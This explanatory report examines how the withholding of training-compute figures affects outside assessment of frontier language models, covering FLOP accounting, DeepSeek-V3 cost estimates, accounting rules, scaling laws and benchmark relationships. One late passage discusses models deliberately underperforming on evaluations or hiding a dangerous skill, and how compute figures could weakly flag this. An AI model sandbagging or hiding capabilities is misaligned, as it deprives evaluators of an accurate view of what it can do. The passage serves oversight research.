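# How disclosure of training compute affects outside assessment of frontier language models

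## Training compute and the people who assess models from outside

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For large language models, the kind of AI behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, it is one of the main inputs to a model's abilities, alongside training data and methods. Developers know the figure because they plan and pay for the computers, but most developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, keep it secret.

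People outside those companies still have to judge the models. A government may need to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid, and an economist may want to know how long the recent pace of improvement can last. The compute figure may be missing, known only roughly, or stated by the developer with no way to check it. How this affects an assessor depends on what they want to find out. Anyone with access to a model can test how capable it is without knowing its compute. They can learn much less from tests about where the capability came from, since more compute and better training methods can produce the same scores. When a developer states a compute figure, test scores provide only a rough check on it.

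### How a language model is trained

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and calculates which token is likely to come next. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of a word. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters.

Pretraining is the first stage. Computers run an enormous body of text through the model, compare its prediction for each next token with the token that follows, and repeatedly adjust the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and reported that it was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of that text came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest from other web pages, books and Wikipedia.

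After pretraining, a model can continue a passage of text but is an unreliable assistant. Developers therefore add post-training, which consists mainly of reinforcement learning. The model produces answers or takes actions, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining gives a model its ability to predict text, and that reinforcement learning teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant.

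The developer then releases the model. Every answer it gives takes further computation, called inference compute, which is not counted in the training total.

### FLOP, the unit of training compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations used to train a model. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's speed. *Notable AI models*, a data page from the Oxford-based research publication Our World in Data, defines training compute as including both pretraining and later fine-tuning, but not all published figures follow that definition.

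Brown and colleagues estimated GPT-3's training compute by counting six FLOP per parameter for each training token. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the total is about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training compute depends on the product of model size and the amount of training text, so a small model can take as much compute to train as a large one. The appendix of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists two DeepMind models with nearly the same training compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, using 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on about four times as much text, using 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP.

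Later models used far more compute than this. Many of the figures in circulation come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of more than 3,700 models and estimates their training compute when developers do not disclose it. The last three rows here come from its mid-2025 list of the largest models.

| Model | Developer and year | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
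|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ | Published by the developer (Brown and colleagues) |
| PaLM | Google, 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Published in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI estimate from hardware and training time |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta, 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI calculation from parameter count and dataset size |
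| Grok-3 | xAI, 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI estimate from training time, hardware and company statements |

By these figures, training Grok-3 took nearly 1,500 times as much compute as training GPT-3 less than five years earlier. Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 estimate "low-precision" and the two estimates below it "high-precision".

### Who assesses models, and what they can see

Members of the public can question a released model and read any documents the developer publishes with it. These usually include scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and some description of safety testing.

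Specialist evaluators do this more systematically. METR, an American non-profit organisation, measures how well models carry out long technical tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests frontier models, some before release. Evaluators need the model and a good set of tasks for this work, which they can do without knowing the training compute.

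Developers sometimes give evaluators access to material they do not publish. METR had such access when it spent part of October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take some of the reasoning on trust.

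Data researchers such as Epoch AI work mostly from public evidence of AI development, including papers, chip sales, data centres and company accounts. The November 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), for example, covers the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an index that combines many benchmarks, the growth of the world's AI computing capacity, and the countries where AI chips end up. Spending is also partly visible. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Such a total covers experiments and service to customers as well as training, so it does not reveal how much compute any one model took to train.

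Academics start from the same public record. They can also vary the compute and observe the effect in experiments on their own small models and on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Few could afford to run such experiments at frontier scale.

Regulators, unlike other outside assessors, may be legally entitled to the training compute figure. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that hardly anyone apart from the companies and "a handful of regulators" can tell where progress in AI is coming from.

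### What assessors use the figure for

An assessor can use a compute figure to estimate how capable a model will be before testing it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats training compute as a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. An assessor who hears that the next model will take ten times the compute of the last one has a reason to prepare harder tests and allow more time for them. The proxy is loose because methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces more capability than it used to.

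Because methods are also improving, nobody can work out how much of recent progress came from compute without knowing how much training compute grew. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, attribute this progress to growth in compute and to better "know-how", and point out that the two face very different limits. More compute requires chips from a small number of factories and electricity that local grids sometimes cannot supply, and new factories and power plants take years to build. Know-how does not have these constraints. If compute accounts for most of the recent gains, shortages could eventually slow the field down, but if know-how does, capabilities could keep rising quickly and leave governments little time to react.

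Forecasters use past compute figures to project future ones. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that there would be around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its more cautious scenario and about 80 in its more aggressive one. It based the projection on a historical trend, in which the compute of the largest training runs grew 4.6-fold a year, and on assumptions about investment and the number of developers. The start of 2027 is now close, but outsiders cannot count the models above that threshold because the developers of the leading models have not published the necessary figures.

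Laws also use training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", so an error in a model's compute figure can change which rules apply to it.

### How disclosure ended

In 2020, Brown and colleagues published GPT-3's total training compute, along with its parameter count, number of tokens, mixture of datasets and type of chip, so outsiders did not have to infer them. OpenAI also measured the chips' performance and power draw for a study of energy use, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), which put the electricity for GPT-3's training at 1,287 megawatt-hours. As late as 2022, a single table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gave the training FLOP for GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, the best-known large language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind.

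In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Yet the same report explains how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final error in predicting text from the results of much smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It plots these results against training compute on a scale that sets GPT-4's own compute to 1, so readers could see that the forecast was highly accurate but not how much compute GPT-4 had used. OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of disclosure.

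Meta and some other developers continued to publish parameter counts and dataset sizes, from which anyone can calculate total training compute. Inflection AI, an American start-up, reported using 10²⁵ FLOP to train Inflection-2. For Inflection-2.5, it reported only "40% of the compute of GPT-4", whose training compute was undisclosed. Epoch AI applied this percentage to its own GPT-4 estimate and got 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the total for the older and weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI judged that implausible and recorded 10²⁵ FLOP instead.

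Disclosure of training compute nearly ceased at the frontier. According to Ritchie, by December 2026 companies had not directly reported the compute of any of the successive leading models on her timeline, and nearly all of those from the past year lacked even an outside estimate. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler warn that the outside estimates that do exist can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

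A partial exception came that same month, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some considerably less, and that outsiders generally overestimate the amount. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), cites a later clarification that the limit includes post-training. The statement gives only an upper limit, without naming the models it covers, and Anthropic is its only source.

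McCandlish's statement is still informative, but it doesn't settle the case that had puzzled outsiders most. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the sudden jump in capability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from the company's overall supply of computing power that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP. That is ten times McCandlish's ceiling of 10²⁶. Both could be right, because McCandlish said "most", and a commenter under backslashN's post suggests that Mythos is probably an exception. If so, a much larger training effort may explain a good part of the jump. If Mythos also took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, better methods must explain more of it, and a developer with far fewer chips might be able to make similar progress.

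## What a training compute figure counts

McCandlish's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP and Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ are comparable only if both counted the same things. A training compute figure can include or exclude the developer's earlier experiments, any use of other models to write training text, and the training that follows pretraining. Even for a single run with agreed boundaries, there are two standard ways to calculate compute, and each involves choices that change the result.

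### Counting the operations

Brown and colleagues used the first calculation for GPT-3:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, explains the factor of six. For each token, the forward pass produces the model's prediction by multiplying a number by each parameter and adding the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, bringing the total to six. If the developer trains the model on the same text several times, its tokens are counted each time.

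Counting two operations in the forward pass is partly a convention. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows as one instruction, and some measuring tools count the pair as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts two, because chip makers do the same when they state a chip's speed. A developer that counted the pair as one would report half as much compute for the same run.

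Many recent models also need a different parameter count. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters sit in separate blocks called experts. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, describe how the model sends each token to one shared expert and to eight of 256 others. The remaining experts do no arithmetic for that token, so the formula takes the 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

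6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An estimate based on all 671 billion parameters would be 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. It would wrongly place the model above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The formula is an approximation even with the right parameter count. It gives 222 billion FLOP per token for DeepSeek-V3, whereas Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, put the figure at about 250 billion. Most of the difference comes from attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the passage. Attention takes more computation per token in longer passages, but the formula ignores passage length. Zhao and colleagues assume 4,096 tokens, and their figure brings the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each token attends only to the tokens before it, but some software counts the full grid of token pairs, including the half that the model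 never uses. Counting that half raises the total to about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter more than the simple formula gives, even though DeepSeek published everything the calculation needs.

### Counting chip time

The second calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rating for one chip, in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for large training runs.

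DeepSeek reported that the full training of V3 took about 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with export rules. Denain and Wu (2026), in the Epoch AI article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, take the H800's peak speed as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that speed, 2.788 million chip-hours would come to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The operation count was 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 33%.

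That peak speed applies to BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in FP8, which uses 8 bits and which the chip can process faster. A faster peak lowers the implied utilisation, to 22% with the 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that Denain and Wu use for FP8. It would be 17% with double the BF16 speed, which is the usual FP8 rating for chips of this family. Neither format's peak is exactly right for V3, because DeepSeek mixed FP8 with more precise formats. Zhao and colleagues, who had the company's own measurements, used the BF16 peak and reported higher figures.

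| Operations counted | Time counted | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | All training | BF16, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 33% |
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | All training | FP8, 1.513 × 10¹⁵ | 22% |
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | All training | FP8, twice the BF16 speed | 17% |
| Including attention to earlier tokens (Zhao and colleagues) | Measured while training | BF16, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 39% |
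| Including the full attention grid (Zhao and colleagues) | Measured while training | BF16, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 44% |

All five rows describe the same chips training the same model. The gap between 33% and 39% comes mainly from whether attention computation is counted, and a little from which chip-hours are included. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, pretraining took 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which leaves about 120,000 chip-hours for everything else, including post-training.

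An outsider who knew only the chip and the hours would have to assume a utilisation. Applying Epoch AI's 30–50% to the BF16 peak gives 3.0 to 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that contains all the operation counts above. Applying the same percentages to the FP8 peak gives 4.6 to 7.6 × 10²⁴, which is too high. The error can be larger when a developer discloses less. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported one week of training on one chip but not the number format, which Epoch AI notes could change the estimate fourfold. Disclosed utilisation is also rare. In Epoch AI's analysis of what drives the growth of training compute, only 22 models had a utilisation estimate. For these reasons, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

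A total in FLOP counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit operation, so readers cannot tell from it which number format was used. Two models with equal training compute may therefore have needed quite different amounts of chip time.

### The $5.6 million figure

Training cost estimates are also usually based on chip-hours. DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million chip-hours by a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour and got about $5.6 million. Denain and Wu consider prices from $1.50 to $3 realistic, which would put the cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

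DeepSeek wrote that its cost figure for V3 covered only the model's official training and excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one component of a system to measure how much it contributes. The figure also left out salaries and was not a record of what the company had paid for its chips.

The $5.6 million figure spread more widely than DeepSeek's caveat about what it excluded. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that V3's benchmark scores, which were close to those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed it was now possible to train a frontier-class model "for less than $6 million". That was fair as a statement about one training run. His comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which had taken 11 times as many chip-hours, was also fair, because the operation counts for the two models differ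 by about the same factor. But people misread $5.6 million as the price of developing such a model from scratch and compared it with the entire budgets of American companies. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter article, at first objected that the cited numbers were "not yet true". A note added later explained that this referred to the public's reaction, since DeepSeek had stated the exclusion openly. heise online's *DeepSeek*, a news report on criticism from the research firm SemiAnalysis, likewise described the $5.6 million as probably only a small part of the total cost. These objections are about what the figure covers, not about DeepSeek's count of chip-hours.

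Another objection is that DeepSeek used its stronger reasoning model, R1, as a teacher for V3 but left the cost of training R1 out of the total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) make this point in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* and conclude that the true cost was "much greater" than $6 million. R1 alone may not justify that wording. Epoch AI puts the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, at about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain the base model it shares with V3. If R1 needed a similar amount, including it would raise V3's total by around 20% in FLOP. The increase in dollars would be larger, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, but the excluded research and experiments could easily have cost more than R1's training.

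### What developers include and leave out

When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team. Developers have since added more reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length. By 2025, they were increasing the compute for it about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. A figure that covers only pretraining could therefore be nearly complete for a model from 2023 but omit much of the total for one from 2026.

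Compute for reinforcement learning is also harder to count. The model first generates answers, which takes only forward passes, at about two FLOP per active parameter per token. It then trains on some of those answers at the usual six FLOP. If a developer discards most of the answers, the standard formula misses the large amount of compute used to generate them. Chip-hours are a poor substitute, because generating text one token at a time leaves a chip's processors idle for much of the time while data loads from memory. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in the body of their article and 1–10% in its appendix, so the same chip-hours could give totals that differ several-fold. Many developers also train separate reward models to score the answers, and the usual totals exclude them.

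Distillation adds the compute of a second model. A smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger "teacher", and typically ends up more capable than if it had learned from the text alone. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Meta distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. A full count would cover the student's training, the teacher's training, and the forward passes in which the teacher produces its predictions. At two FLOP per active parameter, the forward passes of a teacher three times the size of its student use as much compute as the student's training.

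Synthetic data, which is training text generated by another model, raises the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for phi-4, which Microsoft trained on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o, took compute equal to about 25% of the pretraining budget, and it describes this as a relatively extreme case. Epoch AI excludes synthetic data generation from its totals, while the EU's counting rules include it, so the same model can have two different figures that are each correct under their own rules.

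Reused models can make a much larger difference. A developer that starts from an open-weight model benefits from all the compute that went into it. Epoch AI adds the pretraining of such a base model to the total. Casper and colleagues would leave it out if the developer obtained the model free of charge from someone else. Suppose a company spends 10²³ FLOP adapting Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI's convention puts the product's training compute at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 400 times the 10²³ FLOP that Casper and colleagues would count. The larger number is the better guide to what the product might be able to do, although the company itself used only the smaller amount.

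### The final run's share of research compute

Failed runs and experiments are probably the largest item that published figures leave out. Epoch AI estimated their size for OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports on documents OpenAI showed investors, the company spent $3 billion on training compute that year, plus $1 billion on research compute that it was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted the research compute as $2 billion, for a total of about $5 billion of R&D compute.

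It then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the others it estimated FLOP, with ranges as wide as 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ for the video model Sora Turbo, and converted the estimates to dollars. The central estimate for all the final runs together was roughly $500 million, or 10% of the R&D total.

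The inputs are rough, and the spending documents included projections for the last quarter of the year, but the general finding holds even if the estimates are off by a good deal. The GPT-4.5 run cost about $130 million if every input is at the low end of its range and $1.2 billion if every input is at the high end. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion.

Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They matched a year of each company's spending with the models it released over a year that began one quarter later, because developers spend the money before they release the model. To convert each model's FLOP into dollars, they divided by the speed the chips probably achieved and multiplied by an hourly price. They ran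 this calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That adjustment lowers the share too much, because it removes the training of those models but keeps the research behind them in the total. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because the disclosed spending covers services bought from other companies and omits the hardware Z.ai owns.

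These are also shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

If DeepSeek divided its spending as these three companies did, a final run costing $5.6 million would imply between $25 million and $58 million of R&D compute. This is only an illustration, since the percentages cover everything a company released in a year and DeepSeek may have worked differently. Still, it suggests why both sides of the cost dispute had a point. A competitor that already knew which methods worked might pay closer to the cost of the final run, while a company that had to discover them would pay the full R&D cost. Denain and Wu checked whether companies behind the frontier devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax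 seemed to and Z.ai did not, but they consider three companies too few to settle the question.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for the largest developers at their present scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI was still citing the 2024 figure for OpenAI, while estimating that the company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year. The press reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. Epoch AI treats that amount as the company's R&D compute spending, but there is no figure for the cost of its final training runs.

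### Proposed accounting rules

Laws that depend on a compute figure give developers a reason to keep it low. Casper and colleagues wrote their seven principles with this in mind:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs of developing a model, including synthetic data, teacher models and abandoned versions.
2. Leave out the compute behind open resources that the developer obtained free from others. Regulators may still want to count anything the same developer released shortly beforehand, for instance within six months, so that a company cannot exempt its own base model by publishing it.
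3. Leave out work that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact records are impractical, for example when a developer has bought answers from another company's model.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate legal thresholds for cost and for compute, because a developer can lower one by raising the other. Text written by people is expensive and needs no compute, while text written by models is cheap and needs a lot.
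7. Update the thresholds and the rules regularly.

The first principle conflicts with 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies. The Forum would count only the end-to-end training of the model. It would exclude discarded branches and recomputation, which means calculating intermediate results again after deleting them to save memory. Casper and colleagues regard these exclusions as loopholes because a developer near a threshold could move work into the exempt activities.

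Casper and colleagues have a strong case for a broad count, which includes failed runs and experiments, where a legal duty depends on the number. The broad count is less useful for comparing two models. A failed run may teach the engineers something, but it adds nothing directly to the released model's parameters, and one experiment can inform several later models with no obvious way to divide its compute among them. Casper and colleagues accept that some of this ambiguity is unavoidable and rely on the itemised report to make it visible.

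Itemising would also help outside assessors, who could add up the entries their question requires. A usable disclosure would name the model and give pretraining and post-training compute separately, with a margin of error and the method of calculation. If the developer counted operations, readers need the number of active parameters and tokens, including those the model generated during reinforcement learning. If it worked from chip time, they need the chip type, hours, number format and utilisation. Teacher models, synthetic data, reward models and any reused base model should each have an entry. If the developer cannot assign experiments and failed runs to one model, it could report them as a company-wide total for a stated period.

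McCandlish's statement about the Claude models provides little of this. For instance, he doesn't specify whether his limit covers any teacher models. If Anthropic distilled some of the Claude models from a larger one, each of those could have used less than 10²⁶ FLOP but gained much of its ability from a training run that used far more.

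## What compute says about a model's capability

Even a fully itemised figure would describe only the compute used to train a model. To estimate the model's capability from this figure, assessors rely on statistical relationships between training compute and test results. These relationships are much stronger among models built with the same methods than among models from different developers or years.

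### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the resources used to train it. The error is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over many tokens. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

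L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to experiments. E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model, which shrinks as a power of N, and from finite data, which shrinks as a power of D.

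Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times the compute can use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, cites experiments that put β at about 0.37. If α is similar, tenfold compute shrinks both terms to 65% of their former size, which removes about a third of the loss above the floor. The table applies this to a hypothetical model with a loss of 2.3, using the floor of 1.9 from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

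| Compute | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.40 | 2.30 | 10.0% |
| 10× | 0.26 | 2.16 | 11.5% |
| 100× | 0.17 | 2.07 | 12.6% |
| 1,000× | 0.11 | 2.01 | 13.4% |
| Floor | 0 | 1.90 | 15.0% |

Each tenfold increase in training compute lowers a model's loss by less than the one before. Loss is an average over every token, including the many that any model predicts easily, so a small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in a particular skill. A model could get much better at finding security flaws in software with almost no change in its loss, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on that skill. OpenAI could therefore forecast GPT-4's loss accurately without knowing everything GPT-4 would be able to do.

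Benchmark scores also rise unevenly as models improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) model the score on a benchmark as an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero while a model's capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, rises steeply when the two are close, and flattens near 100%. In their example, OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Until models reach the steep part of the curve, past scores are little help in predicting when a skill will appear.

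### How closely test scores follow compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and did not use compute or release date.

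Capability on this scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. To measure the slope, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within one generation share the same methods and data. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 units of capability on average, with a range from 0.28 for Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for Llama 2. The best models of any kind were improving by 0.55 units a year, so the average gain equaled about eight months of progress at the frontier.

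Epoch AI scales its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On this scale, a tenfold increase in compute adds roughly ten points. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Using two or three times as much compute would be enough to explain the four-point gap between the highest and lowest of these scores, and so would a modest difference in methods.

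*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest comparison across developers, covering 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. For models from the same developer and period, a tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, after correcting for guessing. That would raise a score of 30% to 49%, or a score of 50% to 69%. The effect was weaker among the larger models from major developers, where the same increase would raise a score of 50% to only 61%.

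Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% among those from major developers. Nearly half the variation in the full set remained unexplained even after Mertens and colleagues also allowed for developer and release date. Among models from major developers, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th. Where the expected score is 50%, that spread corresponds to scores from about 35% to 65%.

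### Compute as a check on test results

An evaluator who knows a model's training compute can roughly estimate its benchmark score and check whether the actual score falls short. Suppose the expected score on MMLU-Pro is 50% and the model gets 30%. The evaluator may have tested it badly, for instance with unsuitable prompts or too little time to reason. The developer may have specialised the model in something the benchmark does not cover, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can score low on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Or the model may be underperforming deliberately, which an evaluator would most want to catch because the test would then understate what the model can do.

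This model would be expected to score 30% if it had been trained with about a twelfth of its compute. Given the spread that Mertens and colleagues found, a score of 30% places it in the lowest tenth of models. But about a tenth of models that are not deliberately underperforming would also score that low. If one model in 100 were deliberately underperforming, and all such models scored that low, about ten out of every eleven models flagged by this test would be false alarms.

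The compute figure may also be wrong. Mertens and colleagues relied on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. They found the model much less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's. But the numbers of chips and days that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5 imply only 0.9 to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at ordinary utilisation, which would remove between half and all of that difference. More generally, if an evaluator knows a model's compute only to within a factor of 30, an expected score of 50% becomes a range from 24% to 76%, before allowing for differences in efficiency.

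Evaluators can narrow the margin by comparing a model with smaller ones that the same developer trained in the same way. They would need the compute for each model and details of any differences in training. Even then, a general score might not reveal that a model had hidden a single dangerous skill while answering everything else normally. Scores for separate subjects are more sensitive, but they also differ when a model isn't hiding anything. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of ECI and 164 on the software version, a gap that can be explained without assuming that it hid its programming ability.

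A score below what a model's compute predicts is therefore a good reason to test again with different prompts and more inference compute, but it is weak evidence of deception. Scores are also weak evidence of a false compute figure. If a developer reported a fifth of its true compute, its model would look unusually efficient but would still fall within the range that covers 80% of models.

### Why the link has loosened

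Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute these models use while working through a problem. Most of the leading models since late 2024 are reasoning models, and their scores depend much less on pretraining compute.

OpenAI's o1 was the first of these models. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI made it by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o, and that this training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 at its highest setting scored 77%. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Under the relationship Mertens and colleagues found, 10% more pretraining compute would raise a score of 50% on MMLU-Pro by less than one percentage point.

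Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same effect in trends over time. On three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The exception was WeirdML, a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three focus on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so other skills may not have improved as much.

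Reasoning models use more inference compute than other models, so the same trained model can score higher if the evaluator lets it work for longer. Tools such as web search and code execution raise scores further without any extra training. An evaluator comparing a score with training compute therefore has to record how long the model was allowed to work and which tools it had.

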